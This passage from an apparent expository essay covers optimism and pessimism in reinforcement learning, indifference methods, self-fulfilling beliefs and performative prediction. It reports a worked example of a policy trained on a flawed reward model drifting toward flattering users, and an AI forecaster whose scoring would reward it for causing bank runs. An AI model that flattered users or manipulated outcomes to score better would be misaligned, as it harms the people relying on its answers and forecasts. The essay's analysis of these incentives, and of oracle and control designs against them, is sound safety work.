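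2. L(best) − L(chosen) can't be positive, because the program chose the policy with the highest L.
3. L(chosen) − V(chosen) can't be positive either, as long as L is never above the truth.

The loss is therefore no more than the first term. This limit doesn't depend on uncertainty about the other policies, so the program can know almost nothing about a thousand bad options without being any worse off. A program that uses plain averages lacks this protection. When it picks a lucky option in Rashidinejad and colleagues' example, it rates that option at 1 although the true value is 0.25, so the third term is 0.75.

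Pessimism stops an agent from overrating options it has hardly tested, but it can't identify the best option if the data barely cover it. In the van example, if A is the best route and its true average is 0.58, the pessimistic program can't lose more than 0.285 (0.58 − 0.295), however few trips by B and C are in the dataset. If B is the best route, with a true average of 0.70, the program still picks A and loses 0.12. The three terms are then 1.475, −1.07 and −0.285, and a guarantee of losing no more than 1.475 is worthless when scores only run from 0 to 1. The program would have picked B if the dataset had included about 46 trips by B with the same observed average.

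Jin and colleagues extend the result to decisions with several steps. Their program works backwards from the last step, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at each step. If the penalties are large enough to cover its errors, its loss is at most twice the total uncertainty at the steps the best policy would take. For example, if the best course of treatment has three stages, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the program loses at most 0.7, however little the records reveal about other treatments. For one well-studied class of problems, Jin and colleagues prove that no method could do much better in the worst case.

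A pessimistic program can do nearly as well as any policy the records cover well, even if they don't cover the best one. But pessimism isn't always best. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in simple choices like the van's, if more than half the data come from the best option, a program can just copy the most common choice. Its expected loss then shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, much faster than the guarantee for the pessimistic program. If the best option makes up less than half the data, copying can fail completely. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic program also copies the most common choice, and with no penalty it compares plain averages, but no single penalty is best in both cases. The right amount of pessimism depends partly on how skilled the people who produced the data were, which the program may not know.

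### Neural networks and language models

These guarantees require a reliable measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a large neural network. Jiang and Xie report that designers often instead penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Developers use a similar penalty when training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to give answers that score well. To keep it from giving answers that the reward model can't score accurately, they subtract a penalty that depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become during this training.

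Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak restraint, and cite research showing that it alone doesn't keep language models within the data. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the original model flatters the user in one answer in 1,000, and the reward model wrongly scores flattery 0.5 higher than other answers. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the policy with the best score after the penalty flatters the user about 96% of the time. Doubling the weight to 0.1 would cut this to 13%, but would also limit real improvements.

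This penalty is only loosely pessimistic, because the reward model can accurately score answers that the original model rarely gives and can score common ones inaccurately. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from its score would be closer to what the proofs require, if developers could measure that uncertainty accurately.

### Whether the agent believes anything false

Optimistic and pessimistic programs act as if C were very good or very bad without having to believe it, much as a hunter may handle an empty rifle as though it were loaded. Researchers often describe these methods in terms of belief. Rashidinejad and colleagues, for example, advise a program to "tune down the belief" in an average that comes from few trials. But the van program's optimistic index for C is 3.55, which makes no sense as a belief about C's average because no trip can score more than 1. The program's data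 support an interval from −2.55 to 3.55, which rightly rules nothing out after one trip. Optimistic programs use the top of this interval, and pessimistic programs use the bottom.

Szita and Lőrincz's program stores one value for rewards from the real environment and a separate value for the bonus that draws it to unfamiliar places, and it adds the two when it chooses an action. Szita and Lőrincz note that keeping the values separate lets a designer switch off exploration immediately by giving the bonus no weight.

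The cautious choice also depends on the designer's aims, even when beliefs about the options are the same. Suppose one route's true average score lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.2 and 0.8. A program designed to get the best guaranteed score picks the first. Jiang and Xie point out that a program could instead be designed to limit its regret. Either route might turn out to be 0.4 worse than the other, so this program would do best to toss a coin, which limits its expected regret to 0.2.

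An agent may not need biased beliefs to explore. A Bayesian agent starts with credences about how its environment works, updates them on what it sees, and considers the value of information when it chooses. Suppose that in each round it can take a safe reward of 0.6 or try a machine that gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and its credence that the machine gives 1 is 0.4. With one round left, it takes the safe reward. With ten rounds left, it expects 6 from playing safe and 7.24 from trying the machine once and then choosing the better option. It therefore explores, even though it accurately believes that the machine probably gives 0.

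A Bayesian agent can also be cautious without underrating anything. Suppose it has to choose one of the van's routes permanently, and its earlier experience of similar routes counts as much as ten trips averaging 0.5. Its estimates are then 0.59 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.50 for C, so it picks A, as the pessimistic program does. Its estimate for B is below B's plain average because four good trips are weak evidence. If its earlier experience counted as much as only four trips, however, it would pick B.

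An agent can rarely do all the calculations. Szita and Lőrincz note that exact calculation of the best exploration policy is possible only for very simple tasks, and that Bayesian methods need a lot of computation even with simplified assumptions. Optimism gets an agent to explore with less computation, and pessimism gives it some protection without requiring credences about every possible environment.

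### Disbelief and changed rewards

Changing an agent's rewards can have exactly the same effect on its choices as a false belief. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove this for an agent that acts as if some event were impossible. Such an agent behaves like one with accurate credences that gets a fixed reward whenever the event happens and the usual reward otherwise.

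A coin bet illustrates the idea. The bet wins £1 if the coin lands tails and loses £1,000 if it lands heads. An agent that is certain of tails takes the bet. An agent that knows the coin is fair, but whose reward is fixed at 0 whenever the coin lands heads, also takes the bet, because the £1,000 loss doesn't affect its reward. Its expected reward is 0.5 from betting and 0 from refusing.

The proof takes one line. If the event has probability p and the fixed reward is c, the second agent expects

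p × c + (1 − p) × (expected reward if the event doesn't happen).

The agent can't change p or c, so it ranks its policies by their expected reward if the event doesn't happen. The agent that believes the event won't happen ranks them the same way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who wanted a way to control agents, describe a robot that works at a concert. It is supposed to give wristbands to customers who seem old enough to drink, and it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can tell adults from minors by their looks with two-thirds accuracy. A human checks 1% of customers, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot. The robot gives everyone a wristband because this earns it about 0.99 points per customer, while giving them only to people who look like adults would earn about 0.50.

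If the robot acted as if a human checked everyone, it would stop giving wristbands to people who looked too young, because doing so would lose it a third of a point on average and refusing would lose it nothing. The designers can get the same behaviour from a robot that knows checks are rare by making its reward depend only on the customers a human checks.

The equivalence holds only for events that the agent can't influence. Suppose each agent could give up some reward to swap the fair coin for one that always lands tails. The agent whose reward is 0 on heads would give up as much as 0.5, but the agent that was already certain of tails would give up nothing. So an observer could tell the two apart by offering them control over the event, but not by watching them bet on it.

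### When only the shifted value remains

Some agents store only a shifted estimate of each action's value, without an accurate one alongside it. Szita and Lőrincz describe a popular method in which the designer sets the value of every action very high at the start and lets experience bring it down. If the highest possible value is 10 and the designer starts at 100, an action that the agent never tries keeps a value of 100. The agent then has no accurate estimate for that action to use when it finishes exploring.

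R-MAX comes closer to having a distorted world model. Until it has tried an action many times, its model keeps the imaginary result, even if the first few tries have shown that the action leads to a poor outcome. Szita and Lőrincz's program uses each new result immediately. In a task with six slot machines, it earned about 10.0 million points in 5,000 steps, compared with 2.8 million for R-MAX, a figure they took from an earlier paper. In a task about swimming up a river, the scores were much closer, at 3.2 million and 3.0 million. The two programs differ in other ways too, so it isn't clear how much of either gap comes from ignoring early evidence.

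Pessimistic programs can also lose their estimates from before the uncertainty penalty. Jin and colleagues' program works backwards through a decision, using the reduced value of each step to calculate the value of the step before. If a treatment has three stages, each with an estimated benefit of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the program values the whole course at 2.4 rather than 3. Someone with a record of the penalties could add them back, but a neural network trained to produce the reduced values directly may never have calculated the 3.

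The reduced value is meant for choosing among treatments, and it does no harm if the program uses it only for that. But a doctor who read 2.4 as a forecast would underestimate the treatment. The program would make a similar mistake if it later used the reduced values to decide whether to run a trial. It would tend to reject trials of the treatments it had the least data on, even though those trials would provide the most information.

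One could reply that 2.4 correctly measures the expected benefit minus a penalty for uncertainty, so the agent has an accurate belief about an altered reward. This description is fair if the agent uses the number only to rank its options, and we can't tell from its rankings alone whether it has a false belief or an altered reward. The description fits much less well if the agent also uses the number to predict what will happen to a patient, because it will then expect too little benefit even though its data support a more accurate forecast.

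## Beliefs that change their own truth

A belief can benefit someone by making itself true. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reprints a passage from *The Sentiment of Rationality* in which the philosopher William James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape a dangerous position only by a terrible leap. The climber has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. Hope and confidence may enable him to make a leap that would otherwise have been impossible, but if he is afraid, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and miss his foothold.

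James adds that the climber would hesitate in the same way if he had just read *The Ethics of Belief* and so thought it sinful to act on an assumption his experience hadn't confirmed. Its author, the British mathematician W. K. Clifford, thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Pepperdine University's *The Will to Believe* explains that James disagreed, arguing that people may choose to believe without sufficient evidence under certain conditions. The climber is a good example for James because whether he succeeds depends partly on whether he believes he will, so he can't wait for the evidence before making up his mind.

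### Fixed points

If x is someone's credence that she will succeed, and f(x) is her chance of success when she has that credence, then her credence is a fixed point when f(x) = x. The nervous job applicant had two fixed points, but other cases may have more, or none. The table shows three possible patterns.

| Chance of success | Credences that match the chance | Credences that give the best chance |
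| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 if x is above 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | Any above 0.5 |
| 0.2 + 0.7x | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.1 if x is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | None | Any below 0.5 |

Suppose James's climber knows from watching other people jump that the first pattern applies to him. His evidence then rules out every credence except 0.1 and 0.9 but, as in the job applicant's case, it doesn't favor either of those two. He may remember that he usually loses his nerve, and so predict that he will end up at 0.1. But that is evidence about which credence he will have, not evidence that 0.9 would be a mistake. If he can bring himself to 0.9 because he wants to live, he won't believe anything that his evidence counts against.

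Under the second pattern, each increase in the climber's confidence raises his chance of success a little. His credence x equals his chance only when x = 0.2 + 0.7x, which gives x = 2/3. If he starts with a credence of 0.3, his chance is 0.41. If he notices this and raises his credence to 0.41, his chance rises to about 0.49, and further corrections bring him closer to 2/3. So his evidence does settle what he should believe. But he would be more likely to survive if he were certain of success, because his chance would then be 0.9. That certainty would be a useful false belief, like the musician's overconfidence before her audition, since the leap would still fail one time in ten. Under the first pattern, a credence of 0.9 gives him the same chance of survival without any error.

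The third pattern might describe a student who revises only if she thinks she will probably fail. If her credence in passing is 0.9, her chance of passing is 0.1. If she realises this and lowers her credence to 0.1, she starts revising and her chance rises to 0.9. She can tell from her evidence that her present credence is wrong, but any correction will be wrong too. Her teacher can predict the result accurately from her credence, as long as she doesn't hear the prediction. No credence matches her chance of passing because that chance jumps when her credence crosses 0.5. If it changed continuously with her credence, at least one credence would match it.

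### Trading one truth for others

Under the second pattern, certainty also has a better expected Brier score than the fixed point (0.1 compared with 0.22). The climber's certainty is slightly mistaken, but it makes the result of the leap much more predictable. Anyone who cared only about the score, such as a forecaster whose forecasts affect events, would therefore have a reason to be certain.

This is a problem for accuracy-first epistemology, the view that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs and that rules for forming credences are justified as means to accuracy. Hilary Greaves published several cases that test this view in 2013. Konek and Levinstein discuss three of them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017).

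In Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals x, his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is therefore a fixed point. But his expected Brier score is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and 0 at 0 or 1. If Bob wants only to be accurate, he should become certain, whether of clearing the chasm or of falling in.

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending. Her chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it. The only fixed point, where her credence equals her chance, is 0.5, which also gives her the best expected score, 0.25. But if she wants the promotion, she would do best to be certain that she won't get it. Her chance would then be 1, and her belief would be as inaccurate as possible.

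In the hardest case, Imps, Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. She has to choose eleven credences, one that the first child is there and one for each of the others that they will come out.

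If she believes what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence in each is then 0.5, which gives a total expected Brier score of 2.5 (10 × 0.25). If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. She is then completely wrong about one claim and completely right about ten, for a total score of 1. So it seems that, to maximise expected accuracy, she should deny what she can plainly see in return for accuracy about the other children. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

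If there are n children in the summerhouse and Emily believes what she sees, her total inaccuracy is n/4, so taking the bribe improves her score only if there are more than four children. The threshold would be different under other measures of accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein accept that for any measure one can construct a case where taking the bribe gives the best score.

### Having a belief and adopting it

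Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's argument confuses the state of having certain credences with the act of adopting them. They illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If his list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. An act, like the man's shopping, is good if it makes the world fit what the agent wants, while a belief, like the detective's record, is good if it fits the world as it is.

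Konek and Levinstein conclude that someone is epistemically irrational if she prefers another set of credences to her own, or if her evidence means that she ought to. If Emily takes the bribe, she knows that the first child is there, that the other ten are coming out, and that certainty in all eleven claims would therefore be perfectly accurate. Her own credences are less accurate, which makes her irrational. Switching to certainty in all eleven would make each of the ten children only 50% likely to come out, raising her expected total inaccuracy from 1 to 5. But they think this matters only to the practical question of whether she should switch. They agree that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy. Nobody is epistemically irrational for not building a particle accelerator, even though building one might also make their beliefs more accurate.

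In single-claim cases like these, a credence is acceptable on this account exactly when it is a fixed point, provided people know their own credences. Bob may have any credence, Alice must have 0.5, and the climber under the second pattern must have 2/3, even though certainty would get him a better score.

So no credence is rational for the complacent student. Konek and Levinstein accept this result for a similar case, in which Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and certain not to otherwise. They argue that practical rationality can be impossible in the same way. Betsy must press one of two buttons, A or B, which can detect her preferences. If she prefers A, A pays $50 and B pays $100. If she prefers B, B pays $50 and A pays $100. If she has no preference, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. Whether she prefers A, prefers B or has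 no preference, she ought to have a different attitude.

In Konek and Levinstein's view, the rules of rational belief are a means to accuracy only when credences are made to fit the world, and not the other way round. This is their reply to a critic who might object that the account can't justify the rules as a means to accuracy if Emily has to accept less accuracy than she could get. They compare her case to choosing a birthday present. You could buy your partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This may match the gift to her desire better than trying to work out what she wants, but it isn't a good way to choose presents.

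This seems right about what Emily's evidence supports, since the children's mind-reading doesn't make it less obvious that there is a child in front of her. But it also means that expected accuracy alone doesn't decide what to believe, because how the accuracy comes about matters too. Konek and Levinstein say that their theory still judges beliefs by their consequences in the relevant sense, because the value of each state determines which is rational. Carr (2019) argues that only nonconsequentialist theories can support the main results of accuracy-first epistemology. By contrast, *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that critics say permits bribes like Emily's.

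### Anti-experts

Alice's credence affects her boss's decision. A belief can also be evidence against itself without causing anything. Roy Sorensen and other philosophers have discussed "anti-experts", people who are so often wrong about a subject that their believing a claim is a reason to doubt it.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an anti-reliable faculty, which tends to get things wrong, from one that is merely unreliable. If a walker learns that his sense of direction is right only 60% of the time when choosing between two paths, he should hold his beliefs about the way less firmly and rely more on his map. His sense of direction would be anti-reliable if the other path led to the village nine times out of ten, whichever one he believed was right.

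If the problem affected only the walker's first hunch, he could believe the opposite, just as he could navigate by a compass that always points south. But if it affects whatever he ends up believing, his new belief is probably wrong too. Egan and Elga argue that the only stable response to such news is to suspend judgement. If he has a credence of 0.5 in each path, he has no belief for the news to count against. The complacent student can't escape this way, because a credence of 0.5 is enough to stop her revising.

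Egan and Elga also prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a subject. On a yes-or-no question, she leans towards the answer she thinks more likely. If she knows her own credences, she can't think that answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Across a hundred such questions, she can't expect to be wrong about more than fifty.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, rejects the conclusion that it is never rational for "agents like us" to believe ourselves to be anti-experts, people whose beliefs on a subject tend to be wrong. The paper describes cases where this belief makes real people more rational. For example, an investor may keep feeling sure about shares that go on to lose her money. If she thinks of herself as an anti-expert, she may put her savings in a fund that someone else manages. An ideal reasoner would have stopped feeling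 sure as soon as she learned about her record, but many real people can't, and the best they can manage may be to distrust the belief.

### Errors that actions never expose

A false belief can also last because the actions it leads to never produce evidence against it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe their god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. The sun rises every morning, as they expect. Unlike the climber's confidence, their belief doesn't make itself true. The sun would rise anyway, but they never skip the ritual, so they never find out.

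Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. The agent's action is the best one given her beliefs, and what she observes afterwards doesn't change those beliefs, so she repeats the action. Suppose a sunrise adds 10 to the tribe's utility and performing the ritual subtracts 1. They expect 9 from performing it and 0 from staying in bed, although staying in bed would give them 10. Because they are certain that the ritual works, they see no value in testing it.

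A slight doubt could change this. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the sun would rise anyway, and that missing the ritual would lose them only one day's sunshine. Skipping it once would lower that day's expected payoff from 9 to 0.1. But it would also give them a 1% chance of learning that they can skip the ritual and gain 1 on every later day, so it is worthwhile if they care equally about more than 890 later days (about two and a half years).

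Other mistaken beliefs lead people to actions that reveal the mistake. In another of the paper's examples, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting this to reduce their number. Local people breed cobras to collect the bounty, many escape, and the number rises. The governor can't explain this with his existing beliefs, so he revises them and withdraws the bounty. He was no more open-minded than the tribe, since he too had been certain that he was right. He discovered his mistake only because it led him to offer the bounty.

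An agent's beliefs may also never settle. Halpern and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly chooses between left and right. She is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If she keeps choosing right, she eventually concludes that left is better and switches. She then keeps choosing left until she concludes that right is better, and she switches back and forth like this forever. The mistake does her no harm, because the two options are equally good, but no amount of evidence will correct it, since she never considers that they might be the same.

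Halpern and colleagues also model an agent who suspects that she has overlooked something and places some value on being surprised. She might try an action that looks poor, since it could reveal something new. But they note that such an action will appeal to her only when the options she understands offer little, so a tribe that is satisfied because the sun keeps rising may never try one.

The tribe's belief has lasted longer than anyone can remember without doing the tribe any good, so a belief's survival is weak evidence that it is useful. Some uncorrected errors do help, though. Villagers who think a marsh is haunted will stay away from it, which prevents them from discovering that there are no ghosts but also from drowning in the mud. If they knew about the mud instead, they would be just as safe and could still cross the marsh when it froze.

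## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

The climber's confidence affects only his own leap, but a published forecast can change what thousands of people do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the forecast chance of a run is p, the actual chance is

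p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could publish any of these and be accurate, though its readers would much rather it published 0.1.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one like "I apologise", in which saying the words performs the act. A prediction can help bring about the predicted outcome or help prevent it, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each.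 If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and his death then seems to confirm a forecast that may have been wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home, and a good forecast then looks wrong.

A published forecast has these effects whether or not the forecaster believes it, so a forecaster can hold an accurate credence and publish a different forecast.

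### Why an inaccurate forecast can get the best score

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its real credence. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.22 if it reports 0.8 and 0.30 if it reports 1. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is standard for training language models to predict text.

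These rules work only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of an event q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The expected Brier score is then (q − p)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Forecast | Actual chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
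| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast is 0.5, but a forecast of 1 scores much better, as the climber's certainty did, because it makes the event easier to predict. A forecast of 0 scores just as well because it lowers the event's chance to 0.1. A forecaster that cares only about its score therefore has no preference between causing the event and preventing it.

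The accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, but forecasting a run with certainty has an expected score of 0.054, the best of any forecast (lower is better). If the newspaper used the Brier score to train its system, it would be rewarding the system for causing runs, which hurt the bank's customers.

Unlike the climber, this forecaster needn't believe anything false. It reports 1 while knowing that the actual chance is 0.95, and it needs an accurate model of how readers react to work out that 1 is the best report.

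Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the forecaster's real credence gets the best expected score), there are cases where only one forecast is accurate and a different one scores better. They also show that if the relationship between forecast and outcome varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at an extreme, such as 0 or 1. This is because, much as with the potter's optimism about the craft fair, a small departure from the accurate forecast has only a second-order effect on inaccuracy but usually a first-order effect on how predictable the outcome is.

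### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on the forecast's influence, which is the most the actual chance can change for each unit of change in the forecast (0.8 in the example above). For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most its influence multiplied by its distance from 0.5. An influence of 0.05 limits the error to 2.5 percentage points. If the chance is 0.4 + 0.4p, where p is the forecast, the accurate forecast is two thirds, but the best-scoring forecast is 1, which makes the chance 0.8. The error of 0.2 equals the limit. In their simulations of yes-or-no questions, errors could reach the limit whenever the influence was 0.5 or less. At higher influence, errors were smaller than the limit, partly because a forecast can't go below 0 or above 1.

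A designer who knows a limit on how much a forecast can influence the outcome can do better than the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes by making the penalty for inaccuracy always large compared with what the forecaster could gain by moving the outcome. This penalty has to grow exponentially as the chance rises. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the chance is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only where accuracy earned a large reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar drawback.

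Even these rules don't make the forecaster indifferent between accurate forecasts. In the bank example, it would choose a forecast close to either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the rule, and would have a strong incentive to bring about that outcome. Its forecast would be nearly honest, but the forecaster would still be influencing what happens to the bank.

With three or more possible outcomes, such as a bank surviving, failing or being taken over, a designer cannot make the error as small as they like by choosing a proper scoring rule. When the prediction has only a weak influence on the outcome, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is still at least proportional to that influence.

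To see how large errors might be in such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random relationships between forecasts and five possible outcomes, and found the best forecast under the Brier score for 948 of them. The average error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, was 0.10. A forecast that was 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another would have about the same error. In a quarter of cases the error was above 0.138. But forecasts often strongly influenced the outcome in these simulations, so the results don't show how large the errors would be for an ordinary weather or sales forecast.

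### Audits

A user could also punish misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who may have to pay a penalty after an audit. The expert is more likely to fail the audit the further the forecast is from the event's probability before the forecast.

Suppose an event's chance was 0.7 before the forecast, and the forecast moves that chance halfway towards the forecast value. Without audits, the expert gets the best Brier score by forecasting 1, which raises the chance to 0.85. Suppose instead that the probability of failing an audit is the square of the misreport, so that exaggerating by 0.1 carries a 1% risk. The expert's best forecast is then 0.8 if the penalty for failing equals the worst possible Brier score, and 0.71 if the penalty is ten times as large. No penalty brings it down to exactly 0.7, because auditors hardly ever catch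 a tiny exaggeration. Chan proves that this happens with every strictly proper scoring rule unless the original chance is 0, 0.5 or 1.

He proposes paying the expert a fixed fee and keeping the audits. The expert then gains nothing by making the event more predictable, and reports the original chance to avoid the penalty. He admits that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm this way, and that the model assumes auditors know something about the true chance.

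Using the original chance as the standard of honesty has a further problem. In another version of Chan's model, an extreme forecast pushes the chance towards 0.5, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because she seems sure to win. If her chance was 0.9 and the expert forecasts 0.9, her chance falls to 0.64. The expert passes the audit even though the forecast is badly wrong. An accurate forecast would have been about 0.78.

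### Models that change their own data

Developers retrain most predictive models as new data come in. A bank may use a model to predict which borrowers will default, then charge the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants may also change their finances to get a better rating. In either case, developers train the next model on data that the last one's predictions influenced.

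Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a general framework for such predictions in 2020. It uses a distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the data that would result from using it. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, developers can then aim for a model that is performatively stable or one that is performatively optimal. A model is stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that this one produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if its errors on the data it produces are no larger than any other model's errors on the data that the other model would produce. A single forecast scored by a strictly proper rule is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

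The simplest way to look for a stable model is to keep retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works under a condition involving three quantities.

- Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- Strong convexity is the least that the slope of the error curve rises for each unit that the parameters move away from their best values.
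- Smoothness is the most that this slope can change for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Suppose using a new model shifts the data by one unit. The slope of the error curve at the old best parameters then changes by at most the smoothness. Since the slope rises by at least the strong convexity for each unit of movement, the new best parameters are at most smoothness ÷ strong convexity away. Adopting them shifts the data again, by at most sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity. If this is less than 1, each shift is smaller than the last, and retraining converges to a single stable model. The condition is therefore

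sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness.

For one forecast with squared error, strong convexity and smoothness are both 2, so repeated updates converge if the sensitivity is below 1. If a forecast of p makes the event's chance 0.1 + 0.8p, the sensitivity is 0.8. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 sees the event happen 82% of the time and changes the forecast to 0.82. The frequency then falls to 75.6%. After ten rounds the forecast is about 0.54, approaching the stable value of 0.5.

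Updating a forecast repeatedly may never make it accurate if the forecast affects the outcome too strongly. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance p that a side road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam. The actual chance is then 1.1 − 1.2p, limited to between 0 and 1, and the app uses it as the next forecast. A forecast of 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 leads to a chance of about 0.64. The swings grow until the app alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and is wrong each time. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that for retraining to settle, the improvement from each round has to outweigh the shift in the data that the new model causes.

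A stable model can also predict poorly. When the chance is 0.1 + 0.8p, the stable forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast in that example. Retraining compares forecasts on existing data, so it doesn't show that a forecast of 1 would produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models must be close together if sensitivity is low enough, but this guarantee disappears as the effects get stronger.

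Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the optimal model as what a developer usually wants, which makes sense if the only goal is to reduce prediction errors. But a bank could reduce its errors by charging some borrowers so much that they would almost certainly default, and those borrowers would be unlikely to consider that model the best.

### Methods and evidence so far

Retraining needs only data collected under each new model, but it may need many rounds. Borrowers can take years to adjust to a new lending rule, so Kehrenberg and colleagues think the method is practical mainly when the developer can easily simulate people's reactions. Finding an optimal model usually requires more knowledge. One approach is to try various models, use the results to estimate the distribution map, and calculate which model would do best, though errors in the estimated map may make the answer wrong.

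The problem is easier when a prediction changes only the outcome for the person it is about. Some American school districts predict which students may fail to graduate and give them extra help. The prediction doesn't change a student's past marks, so the district only has to learn how each prediction would affect that student's chances of graduating. However, if its model has always labelled similar students high-risk, the data won't show how they would have done without the label.

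Recent theory covers stronger effects. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) claims the first stability guarantees that hold for every distribution map. It uses no-regret learning, in which a program's average error over time approaches that of the best single model for the data it has received. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to choosing at random among all the models the program has used, rather than to its final model.

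This kind of stability may be of little use to someone who needs a forecast. The complacent student, for example, has a 0.1 chance of passing if the forecast she hears is at least 0.5, and a 0.9 chance otherwise. A program that forecasts just above 0.5 half the time and just below 0.5 the other half is approximately stable, because she passes half the time, but each forecast differs from her actual chance of passing by about 0.4.

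The evidence for all these methods is mostly mathematical. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that experiments usually take a real dataset, such as loan records, and add an invented rule for how people respond to the model. Few studies test the methods in the real world, and the field lacks standard benchmarks. The problem these methods address is better documented. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research which found that self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected whether patients survived.

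Kehrenberg and colleagues also advise against some uses of these methods. They wouldn't want an election forecaster to model how voters react to forecasts, even if this made the forecasts more accurate, because people should be able to check that a forecast isn't meant to manipulate them.

### Asking an AI system for advice

Some researchers have proposed building an "oracle", an AI system that answers questions or makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own in the world. They hope it would be safer than a system that acts. But if its designers train it to get the best score, it may learn to use its forecasts to influence events. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this.

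Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed asking an oracle about a world that its answer can't affect. The newspaper could withhold the forecast on a few randomly chosen days and score the system only on those days. Readers' reactions would then have no effect on its score, so it should report the chance of a run when nobody sees a forecast. If that chance is 0.3, it will forecast 0.3 every day, which will be inaccurate on days when the newspaper publishes it, because the actual chance will then be about 0.25. The forecast may still be useful, just as a doctor deciding whether to arrange follow-up care needs to know what would happen without that care.

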